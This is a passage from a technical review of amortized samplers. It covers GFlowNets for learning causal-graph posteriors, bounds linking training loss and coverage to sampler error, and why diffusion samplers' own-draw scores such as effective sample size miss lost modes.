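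On a harder task, building molecules atom by atom, trajectory balance matched Ent-PPO's ELBO, but its EUBO suggested it had lost modes. That EUBO was approximate because Zykova-Myzina and colleagues had no exact draws and used reweighted molecules from a fixed dataset.

### Building a causal graph one arrow at a time

A causal graph is the closest thing to a scientific theory among the objects for which we can compute an exact posterior. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. The arrows cannot form a loop, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Many graphs usually fit limited data about equally well, and choosing a single one would hide the uncertainty about which is right.

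There are 29,281 possible graphs on five variables and about 4 × 10^18 on ten. *Generalizing Metropolis-Hastings for DAG Sampling* (Nikzad and Koivisto, 2026) puts the limit for computing the full posterior at five variables. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that algorithms that compute only certain features exactly, such as the probability of each arrow, can handle about twenty.

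*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) trained a flow network called DAG-GFlowNet to sample from this posterior. It starts from a graph with no arrows and at each step either adds one or stops. A mask excludes arrows that are already present or would complete a loop. A graph with k arrows has k! paths leading to it. The reward is the graph's prior probability times its marginal likelihood, which averages over the possible strengths of the effects.

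Since the network can stop at any graph G, the flow that stops there must equal the reward R(G). The total flow through G is therefore R(G) divided by the probability of stopping. Equating the forward and backward flows between G and a graph G′ with one more arrow gives the condition that training tries to satisfy:

R(G) × P_F(G′ | G) / P(stop | G) = R(G′) × P_B(G | G′) / P(stop | G′)

With two variables, X and Y, there are three graphs: no arrow, X → Y and Y → X. Suppose their rewards are 2, 4 and 4. The last two are equal because, with a standard scoring method, the cause can't be identified from observations alone. An exact sampler stops immediately with probability 0.2 and adds each arrow with probability 0.4. For either arrow, the left side of the condition is 2 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 4, and the right side is 4 × 1 / 1 = 4.

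The loss depends only on the ratio of the two rewards. Adding an arrow from X to Y changes only the part of the score that concerns Y, so the ratio is quick to compute even for large graphs. Training uses a replay buffer and some random steps.

### Checks against exact posteriors

Deleu and colleagues tested the sampler on datasets of 100 observations from 20 five-variable graphs. For each dataset, they computed the exact posterior by scoring all 29,281 possible graphs. They compared the exact and sampled probabilities of three features: an arrow between two variables, a directed path between them, and membership in a variable's Markov blanket, the set of variables that, once known, makes all others irrelevant for predicting it. The two probabilities were strongly correlated for all three features.

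A sampler can match the posterior on each separate feature and still get the distribution over whole graphs wrong. Suppose the posterior gives probability 0.5 to a graph with the arrows A → B and C → D, and 0.5 to a graph with no arrows. A sampler that includes each arrow independently with probability 0.5 matches the posterior probability of each arrow. But half its draws contain exactly one arrow, and the posterior gives such graphs no probability. The sampler's total variation distance from the posterior is 0.5.

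Niu and colleagues measured total variation distance on five-variable graphs, and their partial-episode method again ended closer to the target than subtrajectory balance. Adding the search for high rewards made both methods worse. However, their target was much flatter than the Bayesian posterior and probably easier to learn. To compute a graph's reward, they took its increase in log marginal likelihood over an empty graph, divided it by the true graph's increase, and raised the result to the tenth power. If two graphs increase the log marginal likelihood by 100 and 90 nats, Bayes' rule with equal priors makes the first about 22,000 times as probable. Under their reward, it is only about three times as probable.

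With 10 and 15 variables, they could only estimate the distance, using 32 batches of 128 graphs each. With 10 variables, that covers at most 4,096 of the 4 × 10^18 possible graphs, so the check could easily fail to detect a missing region.

### Larger graphs and more data

Deleu and colleagues also tested networks of 20 and 50 variables, where no exact posterior was available. They measured how close the sampled graphs were to the graph that had generated the data, and found DAG-GFlowNet competitive with MCMC and variational methods. But that comparison doesn't test whether a sampler matches the posterior, because with only 100 observations the exact posterior may give substantial probability to wrong graphs. An overconfident sampler that happened to favour the right graph would then score better than an exact one. Nikzad and colleagues draw the same distinction and measure only how well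 and how quickly a method approximates the posterior.

At 50 variables, DAG-GFlowNet's results varied more between datasets. Deleu and colleagues attribute this partly to underfitting, meaning that the network did not satisfy the balance conditions accurately.

A test on real data allowed a partial comparison with an exact answer. The data were 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, some taken after experimenters had disturbed particular proteins. Eaton and Murphy had already calculated the exact posterior probability of each arrow. The score was the chance that an arrow in the accepted graph receives a higher probability than one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.700, above an established basic MCMC method at 0.665 but well below the exact posterior at 0.816.

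On undisturbed cells alone, every method scored between 0.48 and 0.55, so this measure could not separate good samplers from bad ones. The methods differed more clearly in the variety of graphs they drew. In 1,000 draws, a variational method called BCD Nets produced only two distinct graphs, while DAG-GFlowNet produced many, including graphs that the data could not distinguish from one another.

More data can make the sampler harder to train. If one graph explains the data better than another by an average of 0.1 nats per observation, the difference is 10 nats after 100 observations and 540 after 5,400. Adding a single arrow can then change the reward enormously, and the network has to reproduce these jumps. Scaling down the log rewards would make training easier, but the network would learn a flattened posterior. Deleu and colleagues suggest annealing as a remedy but did not test it.

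*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extends the method by using one flow network to infer both the graph and the strengths of its effects. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) starts with samples from a DAG flow network trained on the protein data and refines them using an expert's answers, which gave better results than starting from a weaker approximation. Distributions with several peaks remain difficult, however. In *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026), da Silva, Souza and Lahlou report that flow networks often fail to reproduce even simple distributions of this kind over fairly small spaces.

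For larger causal graphs, Nikzad and Koivisto cite recent evidence for MCMC that moves directly from graph to graph. Nikzad and colleagues made such a method about 10 to 200 times faster on networks of 37 to 441 variables, mainly by skipping long runs of rejected moves. Given enough time, the method converges to the posterior, whereas a flow network keeps whatever error it has when training stops.

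## What a small but nonzero training loss guarantees

A flow network samples exactly from the posterior when its loss is zero on every path, but training usually stops at a small positive loss. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the sampler's error that depends on the remaining loss. The bound also depends on how well the training data cover the places where the sampler and posterior disagree, and a low loss guarantees nothing unless that coverage is known.

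### The bound and its terms

The bound applies to the symmetric KL, which is the sum of reverse KL and forward KL:

symmetric KL ≤ c × √(2 × coverage ratio × loss)

The terms are easiest to define when each theory has only one path. The loss is then half the square of log [ Z p(x) / R(x) ], averaged over the training data. The quantity c is the sum of |p(x) − π(x)| over all theories, which is twice the total variation distance and therefore at most 2.

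Dividing each of those differences by c gives the discrepancy distribution, which shows how the disagreement between the sampler and the posterior is spread over the theories. Each theory has a ratio of its share of the discrepancy to its share of the training data, and the largest of these is the coverage ratio. It is infinite if the sampler and the posterior disagree on a theory that never appears in the training data.

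When several paths lead to each theory, the same definitions apply to paths. For flow matching and detailed balance, the definitions apply to states and steps, and c can be as large as twice the length of the longest path.

### Why the bound holds

Adding the formulas for the two divergences gives

symmetric KL = Σ [ p(x) − π(x) ] log [ p(x) / π(x) ]

Write h(x) for the log-ratio in the loss. It differs from log [ p(x) / π(x) ] only by the logarithm of Z divided by the true total reward, which is the same for every theory. The differences p(x) − π(x) add up to zero, so this constant cancels:

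symmetric KL = Σ [ p(x) − π(x) ] h(x)

The right side is at most c times the average size of h over the discrepancy distribution, which is at most c times the root mean square of h over the same distribution. Switching to the training data shrinks the average of h² by at most a factor of the coverage ratio. The average of h² over the training data is twice the loss, which gives the bound. When there are many paths, the proof compares distributions over paths, whose divergence is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions over finished theories.

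Hu and colleagues credit *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) with an earlier bound that also combines an average squared log-ratio with a mismatch factor. The earlier bound uses normalized posterior probabilities, whereas the unknown total cancels in Hu and colleagues' bound.

### Applying the bound to a nearly missing theory

The earlier sampler, with Z equal to 9, draws theories A, B and C with probabilities of about 2/3, 1/3 and one in a million, while their posterior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The absolute differences are 0.067, 0.033 and 0.1, which add up to 0.2, and theory C accounts for half of that total. If the sampler trains on its own draws, C makes up a millionth of the training data, and the coverage ratio is 0.5 / 0.000001, or 500,000.

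| Sampler | Training data | Loss | Coverage ratio | Bound (nats) | True symmetric KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C once in a million draws | Own draws | 0.0000675 | 500,000 | 1.64 | 1.16 |
| C once in a million draws | Each theory equally often | 22.5 | 1.5 | 1.64 | 1.16 |
| 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | Own draws | 0.025 | 2.5 | 0.070 | 0.056 |

The first two rows describe the same sampler. Its loss is about 330,000 times higher when training visits each theory equally often, but the coverage ratio is lower by the same factor, so the bound doesn't change. The sampler in the third row has a higher on-policy loss than the one in the first row, but its bound and true error are both much lower.

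Making the first sampler worse would lower its on-policy loss further. If it produced C once in a billion draws, the on-policy loss would fall by a factor of about 400, while the true symmetric KL would rise from 1.16 to 1.85 nats.

Users can't calculate the coverage ratio in a real problem, because that requires the posterior probabilities they are trying to learn. The full-support condition of Whitammer and colleagues keeps the ratio finite in a finite space but doesn't limit its size. The theorem also concerns the average loss over all possible training draws, not the loss measured in one run. The measured loss is zero if the run never draws C.

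Visiting every theory equally often works for three theories but not for 10^30. If one theory accounted for half the discrepancy, its coverage ratio under uniform training would be about 5 × 10^29. With c still at 0.2, the loss would have to fall below about 2.5 × 10^−31 to bring the bound down to 0.1 nats.

### When the gradient is zero but the error is not

Training can also stall with an error that no small change to the parameters would reduce. The graph neural network described earlier had to give two actions equal probability even though they led to rewards of 4 and 8. Training can only adjust Z, which settles at about 11.3 and leaves log-ratios of 0.35 and −0.35. Changing Z would move one log-ratio closer to zero and the other farther from it, so the gradient is zero although the loss is 0.06.

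Hu and colleagues call this leftover part of the log-ratios the residual. To find it, they take the best correction to the log-ratios that a small parameter change could make, judged on the training data, and subtract it. Let ε be the largest root-mean-square size of the residual over all parameter settings. Their second theorem is

symmetric KL ≤ c × [ √(coverage ratio) × ε + (M / λ) × size of the gradient ]

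Where the sampler and posterior disagree, M is an upper bound on how strongly the log-ratios respond to the parameters. λ is the weakest response on the training data, ignoring parameter changes that have no effect there. In the graph network example, c is 1/3, the coverage ratio is 1, ε is 0.35 and the gradient is zero. The bound is therefore 0.116 nats, which is exactly the true symmetric KL.

A tabular model, which stores a separate number for each choice, has an ε of zero. If coverage is finite and the other conditions hold, every point where its gradient is exactly zero gives the correct distribution. A nearly zero gradient is less informative. Suppose the sampler that almost never draws C is tabular and trains on its own draws. Its gradient is only about 0.00002 in size, so training might appear to have finished. But the bound divides by λ, which is about 0.0000015, so it is still about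 3.5 nats.

### How quickly training approaches the target

The third result bounds the error after T training steps. With suitably shrinking step sizes, the average loss is at most a constant times (ε² + 1/T), and the average symmetric KL is at most a constant times (ε + 1/√T). Halving the part of the symmetric KL bound that doesn't depend on ε eventually takes four times as many steps. Both bounds apply to the final network, not just the best one found during training.

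The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, the gradient noise is bounded, and the same bounds on ε and λ hold at every step. Converting the loss into a symmetric KL also requires a single bound on the coverage ratio that holds throughout training.

If the training data change along with the sampler, each update can partly undo the progress of the last. A further condition limits this effect. Drawing half the data from a fixed exploration distribution reduces the loss's sensitivity to such changes by about 30%, but it also changes λ and the coverage ratio. If a separate rule updates the backward policy, those updates must shrink in proportion to T^(−3/2) to preserve the rates above.

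In a very large hypothesis space, coverage and λ are the conditions most likely to fail. Even if they hold, the constants can be enormous. The proof's step-size schedule includes a delay of more than 1/λ steps, and the 1/T term hardly shrinks until the delay has passed. For the three-theory sampler, with a λ of 0.0000015, the delay is more than 600,000 steps. If many theories each appeared once in 10^30 draws, the delay would be about 10^30 steps. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage, λ and the changes in the training data need checking in practice, especially with neural networks.

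### How many samples training needs

*Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) gives earlier convergence rates for a different set of losses. Its detailed balance loss, for example, squares the difference between the flow ratio and 1 instead of the logarithm of the ratio. The smallest squared gradient found during training falls as 1/√T for flow matching and as 1/T^(1/3) for detailed balance. The flow-matching proof produces an extra factor of log T, which the stated rate omits. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee an accurate sampler, as the graph network example shows.

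In another of Yu's theorems, the required number of samples is proportional to the largest ratio between a path's target probability and its probability in the training data. For the sampler that almost never draws C, this ratio is 100,000 with on-policy training and 1.8 when training visits each theory equally often. But the proof only covers the number of samples needed to estimate the gradient accurately at one point in training, which may not be enough to produce an accurate sampler.

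A third theorem does address the accuracy of the learned distribution. To reach a total variation distance of d with probability 1 − α, the number of sampled paths should grow in proportion to

number of states × longest path × log (number of states / α) / d²

If each theory consists of 100 yes-or-no assumptions added in a fixed order, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 states. For a distance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 2 × 10^36 paths, times an unknown constant.

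The theorem assumes that each state appears in at least a fraction c/N of the sampled paths, where N is the number of states and c is a constant. Yu calls the assumptions mild, but this one rules out the exploration problem unless c is tiny. In the earlier chain of 100 states, an untrained sampler reaches the end about once in 10^30 draws, so c would have to be about 10^−28. The proof treats c as an ordinary constant and omits it from the final formula.

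Yu also studied how errors in individual steps combine along a path. The expected squared error in a path's flow is at most a constant times (1 + γ)^L times the sum of the squared errors in its steps, where L is the path's length and γ is a positive number that depends on the problem. If γ were 0.1, (1 + γ)^L would be 6.7 after 20 steps and about 14,000 after 100. This is only an upper bound, so the errors may grow more slowly. The sample-count theorem assumes much slower growth, in proportion to the square root of the path's length.

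### Where the imbalance lies

The same proportional error can do very different amounts of damage in different parts of a flow network. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva and colleagues start with an exact network, add extra flow δ at one state, and send it through one of the next states to the finished objects beyond. If the original total flow is F, the total variation distance is between

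[ δ / (F + δ) ] × (1 − target probability of all the objects beyond)

and

[ δ / (F + δ) ] × (1 − smallest target probability among them)

A tree that splits in two at each of ten steps produces 1,024 finished objects. If they all have equal rewards, adding 10% to the flow through one of the first two branches, spread evenly over the 512 objects beyond it, produces a distance of 0.024. Adding 10% to the flow into a single finished object produces a distance of about 0.0001, which is about 240 times smaller.

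These formulas apply only to extra flow added to a network that was already exact, so they don't bound the error of a sampler with a given training loss.

Da Silva and colleagues used the analysis to design a version of detailed balance that weights each step by the inverse of the number of finished objects reachable from it. It converged faster than ordinary detailed balance on two of their four tasks and performed similarly on the other two. The weighted version did much worse than ordinary detailed balance in a later test by Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 cells per side, its total error was 1.88 out of a maximum of 2, compared with 0.28 for ordinary detailed balance.

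Da Silva and colleagues also proposed a way to check a trained sampler without knowing the total reward. It takes small sets of objects, rescales the sampler's probabilities and the rewards to add up to 1 within each set, and averages the total variation distance between the two across sets. On two tasks, this score had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 with the true distance. But for the three-theory sampler, the set containing only A and B shows no error, because their relative probabilities are correct. The published implementation takes its sets from batches of sampled paths, so the check can still miss C if the policy generating those paths almost never reaches it.

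### Limits on every path

Lei and colleagues avoid the coverage ratio by limiting the loss on every path instead of its average. If no log-ratio is larger than k in either direction, then

total variation distance ≤ 1 − exp(−2k)

Under this condition, the learned Z differs from the true total by at most a factor of exp(k), so p(x) is at least exp(−2k) times π(x) for every theory. For the sampler that draws 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the largest log-ratio is 0.41, which bounds the distance at 0.56. The true distance is 0.1. For the sampler that almost never draws C, the largest log-ratio is 11.6 and the bound is almost exactly 1, which allows practically any error. The bound can't be small when a theory is nearly missing, but finding k requires checking every path.

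With detailed balance, small errors can add up over the steps of a path. Limiting every step's log-ratio to 0.01 gives a bound of 0.86 for paths of 100 steps. With trajectory balance, the same limit applies to the log-ratio of each complete path and gives a bound of 0.02.

Lei and colleagues also showed that a nearly exact sampler can have a very large loss on some paths. Suppose a sampler has learned a tree with 59,049 finished objects, where one object has a reward of a millionth and the rest have a reward of 1. If that object's reward rises to 1, the total variation distance between the sampler and the new target is only about 0.000017, but the squared log-ratio on the object's path is 191. A spike in the loss can therefore come from an object that hardly affects the overall distribution.

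In experiments by Lei and colleagues, the loss had its largest spikes on the grid with 16 cells per side, where trajectory balance had an average total error of 1.42. On a grid with 32 cells per side, the spikes were smaller but the total error rose to 1.875, which is what we would expect from a sampler confined to one of the grid's 16 equal corners. They attribute the smaller spikes to the sampler rarely reaching more than one high-reward region.

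One proposed way to reduce extreme losses is to add the same artificial flow to both sides of the balance condition. In the three-theory example, adding a flow of 1 to both sides for C reduces its squared log-ratio from 135 to 0.48 without changing the sampler. The error bound then needs an extra factor of 1 plus the added flow divided by the total reward. The bound becomes 0.83, still far above the true distance of 0.1.

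On a task with about 268 million RNA sequences, a sampler trained this way found 704 of 8,967 modes in 100,000 final draws. The next best method found 620.

To avoid checking every path, Lei and colleagues offer a test based on random draws. The user takes m paths that end at draws from the true posterior and n paths from the sampler. If none has a log-ratio larger than k, then with confidence 1 − 2α,

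total variation distance ≤ exp(2k) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n

With 1,000 paths from each source, a k of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.11, regardless of the number of theories. This test would easily detect the nearly missing theory C, because about 100 of the 1,000 posterior paths would end at C. But the test requires exact draws from the posterior, and people who need an amortized sampler usually don't have them.

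For large problems, Lei and colleagues therefore restrict the test to a list of the best objects found so far, such as the top 10,000 RNA sequences. The result then applies only within that list. If the list contains A and B but not C, the three-theory sampler passes with log-ratios of zero. The result extends to the whole space only if the learned Z is also close to the list's total reward and the objects outside the list have very little reward. The sampler meets the first condition exactly, because its Z of 9 is the combined reward of A and B. It fails the second because C is outside the list and has too much reward, but a user who has never found C cannot know that.

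## Diffusion samplers and why standard scores miss absent peaks

Flow networks usually build discrete objects, but many posteriors cover continuous quantities, such as the parameters of a simulator or the positions of atoms in a molecule. A diffusion sampler samples them by moving a random point through many small steps until it becomes a draw from the target. Its users can compute the unnormalized target at any point but usually have no exact draws from it, so they often judge the sampler by scores computed from its own draws. These scores can be almost perfect even when the sampler misses most of the posterior.

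### From noise to a draw

The sampler first draws a point x from a broad bell curve, then repeats one update:

new x = x + drift(x, t) × Δ + σ × √Δ × fresh random noise

Here t is the time reached so far, Δ is the length of a time step and σ sets the amount of noise. A neural network computes the drift, the non-random part of the move. The point after the last step is the draw, and training adjusts the drift until the draws follow the target. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of samplers, used 128 steps.

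An image generator works in the same way but learns from examples. Training adds a known amount of noise to a real image, and the network learns to predict the clean image from the noisy one. Each kind of image appears in training as often as in the data, so training covers every peak. In an experiment from *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026), a trained diffusion model reproduced the relative sizes of two distant peaks, while Langevin sampling, an MCMC method that follows the gradient of the log density and adds noise, failed to do so.

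Near a peak that is far from the others, the gradient of the log density barely depends on the peak's share of the probability. If that share is v, the log density near the peak is log v plus a term for the peak's shape, and log v disappears from the gradient because it is constant. Changing the shares of two distant peaks from 50/50 to 90/10 therefore hardly alters the gradient near either one. Adding enough noise makes the peaks overlap, and in the overlap the gradient does depend on the shares. An image generator learns these noisy gradients from its examples, but a sampler without examples has to work them out from points it has found itself.

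### Training without examples

One family of methods compares paths, as trajectory balance does. A fixed noising process leads from any finished point back to the starting bell curve. Each path then has a weight:

w = (unnormalized target at the last point × density of the noising steps back) / (density of the starting point × density of the steps forward)

If w is the same on every path, the sampler is exact and w equals the total, Z, by the same proof as for trajectory balance. Training can either reduce the variation in log w or maximize the average of log w over the sampler's own paths. This average is the ELBO, and maximizing it minimizes a reverse KL.

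Most of these samplers include the target's gradient as a separate term in the network's drift, so at the start of training they behave much like Langevin samplers. In *No Trick, No Treat*, He, Du and colleagues (2025) removed this term from a standard design, the denoising diffusion sampler (DDS), and trained the sampler on a mixture of 40 Gaussian peaks. They measured the ELBO and the EUBO, its counterpart for draws from the target. An exact sampler would score 0 on both.

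| Training loss | ELBO, with gradient | EUBO, with gradient | ELBO, without | EUBO, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −0.45 | 0.49 | −1.93 | 28.52 |
| Variance of log w | −0.90 | 0.77 | −2.07 | 16.26 |
| Trajectory balance | −1.73 | 1.36 | −2.62 | 23.00 |

Without the gradient, the samplers lost many peaks, although their draws had covered all 40 before training. The ELBO fell by at most 1.5 nats, while the EUBO rose by 15 to 28. For comparison, a sampler that drew perfectly from 6 of 40 equal peaks would have an ELBO of −1.90.

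A second family, called matching methods, avoids storing whole paths. In *Bridge Matching Sampler*, Blessing, Richter and colleagues (2026) run the current sampler in each round, keep its final points and pair each with a fresh starting point. They then pick a point on a random path between the two and train the drift there towards a value that depends on the target's gradient at the final point. Repeating this should bring the final points closer to the target. But a peak where no final point lands contributes no gradients, and Blessing and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can carry almost no information about the relative sizes of distant peaks.

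*Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) reports that if the sampler captures only a few peaks early in such training, the loss tends to reinforce them. To counter this, the method limits how far each round can move the sampler. The Bridge Matching Sampler uses a similar method, damping, which mixes the new drift with the old one. At one setting in the experiments, each round moves the drift only an eleventh of the way to its new value.

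### Two equal peaks with one lost

Suppose the unnormalized target has two equal, well-separated peaks and integrates to 10, and the sampler draws perfectly from the right-hand peak but never from the left. Each draw's importance weight is the unnormalized target divided by the sampler's density. The right-hand peak integrates to 5, so every draw has weight 5.

The usual formula for the effective sample size of n draws, as a fraction of n, is

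(sum of the weights)² / (n × sum of the squared weights)

With every weight equal to 5, this is (5n)² / (n × 25n) = 1, or 100%.

| Score from the sampler's own draws | Exact sampler | Sampler with one peak lost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of every draw | 10 | 5 |
| Effective sample size | 100% | 100% |
| Estimated total (average weight) | 10 | 5 |
| ELBO (average log weight) | 2.30 | 1.61 |

The last two rows differ, but a user can't tell which column is correct without already knowing the total. *Introduction to Normalizing Flows for Lattice Field Theory* (2021), a tutorial for physicists, describes an effective sample size of 1 as perfect independent sampling. It also warns that small batches overstate the score and can miss whole regions.

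Now suppose the sampler reaches the left-hand peak once in a million draws. A test with 10,000 draws has a 99% chance of containing none from that peak, in which case the effective sample size is still 100%. If one does appear, its weight is about 5 million, the effective sample size drops from 10,000 draws to about one, and the estimated total jumps from 5 to about 505. With infinitely many draws, the average weight would be exactly 10 and the effective sample size 0.0004%. A 95% chance of seeing the peak at least once requires about 3 million draws.

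*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) measured the same effect on eight Gaussian peaks in 16 dimensions. A sampler that matched one peak exactly had an effective sample size of 98% to 99.6% while missing 87% of the probability. Normalizing flows trained with reverse KL reached only two of the eight peaks and missed 78% to 87% of the probability, but their effective sample size was still 91% to 96%.

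Physicists have run into this when estimating free energy, which is −T log Z at temperature T. If a sampler loses one of two equal peaks, the estimate is too high by T log 2. *Machine Learning of Thermodynamic Observables in the Presence of Mode Collapse* (2021) compared an intact flow with a collapsed one, both trained on a physical system with two modes. Estimates from the flow's draws and from the target's draws agreed only for the intact flow. Averaging the inverse weight over the target's draws gives the correct answer. The inverse weight is 1/5 on the peak that the flow kept and 0 on the other, so the average is 1/10 and the total is 10.

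This check requires representative draws from the target. Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, point out that someone with such draws can measure most quantities directly, without a flow. Free energy is an exception, because standard methods need many separate Markov chains to calculate it.

### Wrong proportions

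Effective sample size does detect a sampler that reaches every peak but samples them in the wrong proportions. For the three theories with weights 6, 3 and 1, a sampler that draws each one equally often has importance weights of 18, 9 and 3, which give an effective sample size of 72%. The importance weights average 10, the correct total, so comparing totals shows no error.

Xu proved in general that effective sample size can't detect lost peaks and that the estimated total can't detect wrong proportions among the peaks that remain. He tested the second case on a many-well target with two wells in each of five coordinates, which gives 32 peaks of unequal size. One sampler visited every peak equally often, which put 64% of the probability in the wrong peaks. Its estimated total was within 1% of the true total, but its effective sample size was only 14%.

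Both failures can occur in the same kind of diffusion sampler. Xu trained one on the many-well target, and it reached one of the 32 peaks, missing 57% of the probability. Runs with a different gradient limit reached all 32, but their proportions were off by 56%.

### Benchmarks with known peaks

*Beyond ELBOs* showed that the usual scores had been misleading. Blessing and colleagues tested samplers on targets with known peaks and measured coverage on a scale from 0, when every draw comes from one peak, to 1, when draws are spread evenly over all of them. On mixtures in two dimensions, every method found all the peaks except the one that fits a single bell curve. In 50 and 200 dimensions, only the diffusion samplers avoided collapse by this measure.

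On one target, which generated small pictures of clothing, the ELBO ranked the samplers in the wrong order for coverage. A single bell curve scored −58 with a coverage of 0, while DDS scored −2,618 with a coverage of 0.62. The DDS pictures were poor, but they showed several kinds of clothing. The bell curve also had the better EUBO, at 939 against 3,925 (lower is better). A diffusion sampler's bounds compare whole paths rather than final points, so they are looser and hard to compare with those of other methods.

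*Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié, 2025) recommends reporting the share of draws in each peak. Its test distribution has two peaks, holding two thirds and one third of the probability, and the experiments vary the distance between the peaks and the number of dimensions. DDS did well on the easiest versions but got worse as both increased, even though it was tuned using true samples, which real users would not have. A simple MCMC method sometimes gave the same estimate in every run, but only because its chains never left the peak where they started.

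Results since then are much better. With damping, the Bridge Matching Sampler avoided collapse on mixtures of 20 Gaussian peaks in up to 2,500 dimensions. On a cluster of 55 particles, the distance between the sampler's energy distribution and the correct one was 2.36, compared with 21.97 for the best earlier method. However, the energy distribution can look correct even when whole peaks are missing, and this cluster has proved easy to sample with MCMC.

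Small molecules are a harder test of coverage because they have several stable shapes. On alanine dipeptide, which has 22 atoms, damping reduced the Bridge Matching Sampler's error in the distribution of backbone angles from 0.311 to 0.068. On the larger alanine tetrapeptide, training diverged without damping. *Flow Sampling* (2026) found all eight tetrapeptide modes that appear in long molecular simulations, but this test can't detect that a mode is missing if the simulations missed it too.

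### The cost compared with parallel tempering

Researchers often measure the computation needed to sample a physical system by the number of energy evaluations, each of which computes the unnormalized target at one point. The usual baseline is parallel tempering, which runs several Markov chains at once, some on flattened versions of the target where it is easy to cross from one peak to another. Neighbouring chains sometimes swap their points, so a chain on the real target can reach a new peak without crossing the valley between them.

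Rissanen, OuYang and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion*, compared several diffusion samplers with a simple alternative: run parallel tempering first, then train an ordinary diffusion model on the results. Their own method alternates between the two. It starts with flattened targets and uses the diffusion models to predict samples for the next, less flattened one. These are the results on a 32-dimensional many-well target:

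| Method | Distance from true samples | Energy evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| DDS | 7.60 | 1.1 billion |
| DiKL, a one-step sampler | 6.59 | 8.0 billion |
| Parallel tempering, then a diffusion model | 5.04 | 8.0 million |
| Progressive tempering sampler | 4.99 | 5.3 million |

The simple alternative was more accurate than DDS and used about 140 times fewer evaluations. He and colleagues also found that almost all the samplers they tested needed orders of magnitude more evaluations than parallel tempering. The progressive method was still slower than parallel tempering in elapsed time, because it trains a network at each stage. Once trained, though, a diffusion model can produce independent draws without another long run.

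Training a diffusion model on the output of parallel tempering restores the advantage of having examples, but those examples can be wrong. Grenioux and colleagues found that parallel tempering also lost accuracy as the peaks moved apart and the number of dimensions grew. The diffusion model would learn any errors in the proportions. *Diffusion Path Samplers via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) still describes parallel tempering as largely the gold standard.

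### Reweighting, resampling and replay

Importance weighting can correct a sampler that visits both of two equal peaks but draws from them 90% and 10% of the time. If the unnormalized target has a total mass of 10, draws from the first peak have a weight of 5.6 and draws from the second a weight of 50, so each peak contributes half of any weighted average. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to 36%, so 1,000 weighted draws give about as much precision as 360 independent draws from the target.

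Diffusion samplers are harder to correct than normalizing flows, which give an exact density for each draw. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) explains that a diffusion sampler has no exact density to use in the weights because many paths can lead to the same final point. Path weights can be used instead, but they vary more. In *Diffusion-based Annealed Boltzmann Generators* (2026), Grenioux and Noble tested corrections that move through a series of intermediate distributions. Those that worked with a perfectly learned diffusion model did much worse with a trained one, mainly because its density estimates were inaccurate.

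Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights gradually. It moves a population of points, called particles, through a series of distributions from a simple one to the target. At each stage it weights the particles, then resamples them by copying those with high weights and discarding many with low ones. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 particles are at one of two equal peaks and 100 are at the other. Resampling brings the numbers to about 500 each, although the second group contains at most 100 distinct points. A few MCMC steps then spread the copies out. If no particles are at the second peak, resampling has none to copy there, and the peak's share stays at zero unless an MCMC step happens to reach it.

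The early stages offer the best chance of finding every peak, because the distributions are still broad. Sequential Monte Carlo recovered the correct shares in many of the two-peak tests by Grenioux and colleagues, but failed when the peaks were far apart in many dimensions. Its coverage was 0 on the clothing target in *Beyond ELBOs*.

Another option is to use the learned sampler to propose moves within parallel tempering, which accepts or rejects them. In *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports* (2025), a diffusion sampler gave two modes of a four-particle system the wrong probabilities when used alone, but the correct ones when used inside parallel tempering.

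Replay with local search changes the training data instead of the final draws. *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) stores points that the sampler has found and improves them with short MCMC runs. To train on a stored point, it runs the noising process backwards from that point and applies trajectory balance to the resulting path. This keeps a peak in the training data even if the sampler has stopped visiting it. Trajectory balance works with off-policy paths, so the stored points don't need to be in the right proportions.

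But the search starts from points already in the store. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) runs this search once every 500 training rounds, using 100 chains of 500 steps each. Chains that short are unlikely to cross a deep valley. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) therefore rewards its MCMC search for reaching unfamiliar points. This makes a new peak easier to find but does not guarantee that the search will reach it.

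### Searching the target for missing peaks

Xu proposes looking for peaks in the target itself instead of relying on the sampler's draws. His check climbs to the nearest peak from each of several hundred random starting points. It uses each peak's height and curvature to estimate how much probability the peak holds, then compares this with the share of the sampler's draws that land there. It therefore detects both missing peaks and wrong proportions, without needing the sampler's density.

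With 256 starting points, the check estimated the missing probability on the many-well target to within about 0.001. This took 2.7% as many evaluations as training the sampler. In another many-well test, parallel tempering was as accurate as the check but needed about 16 times as many evaluations.

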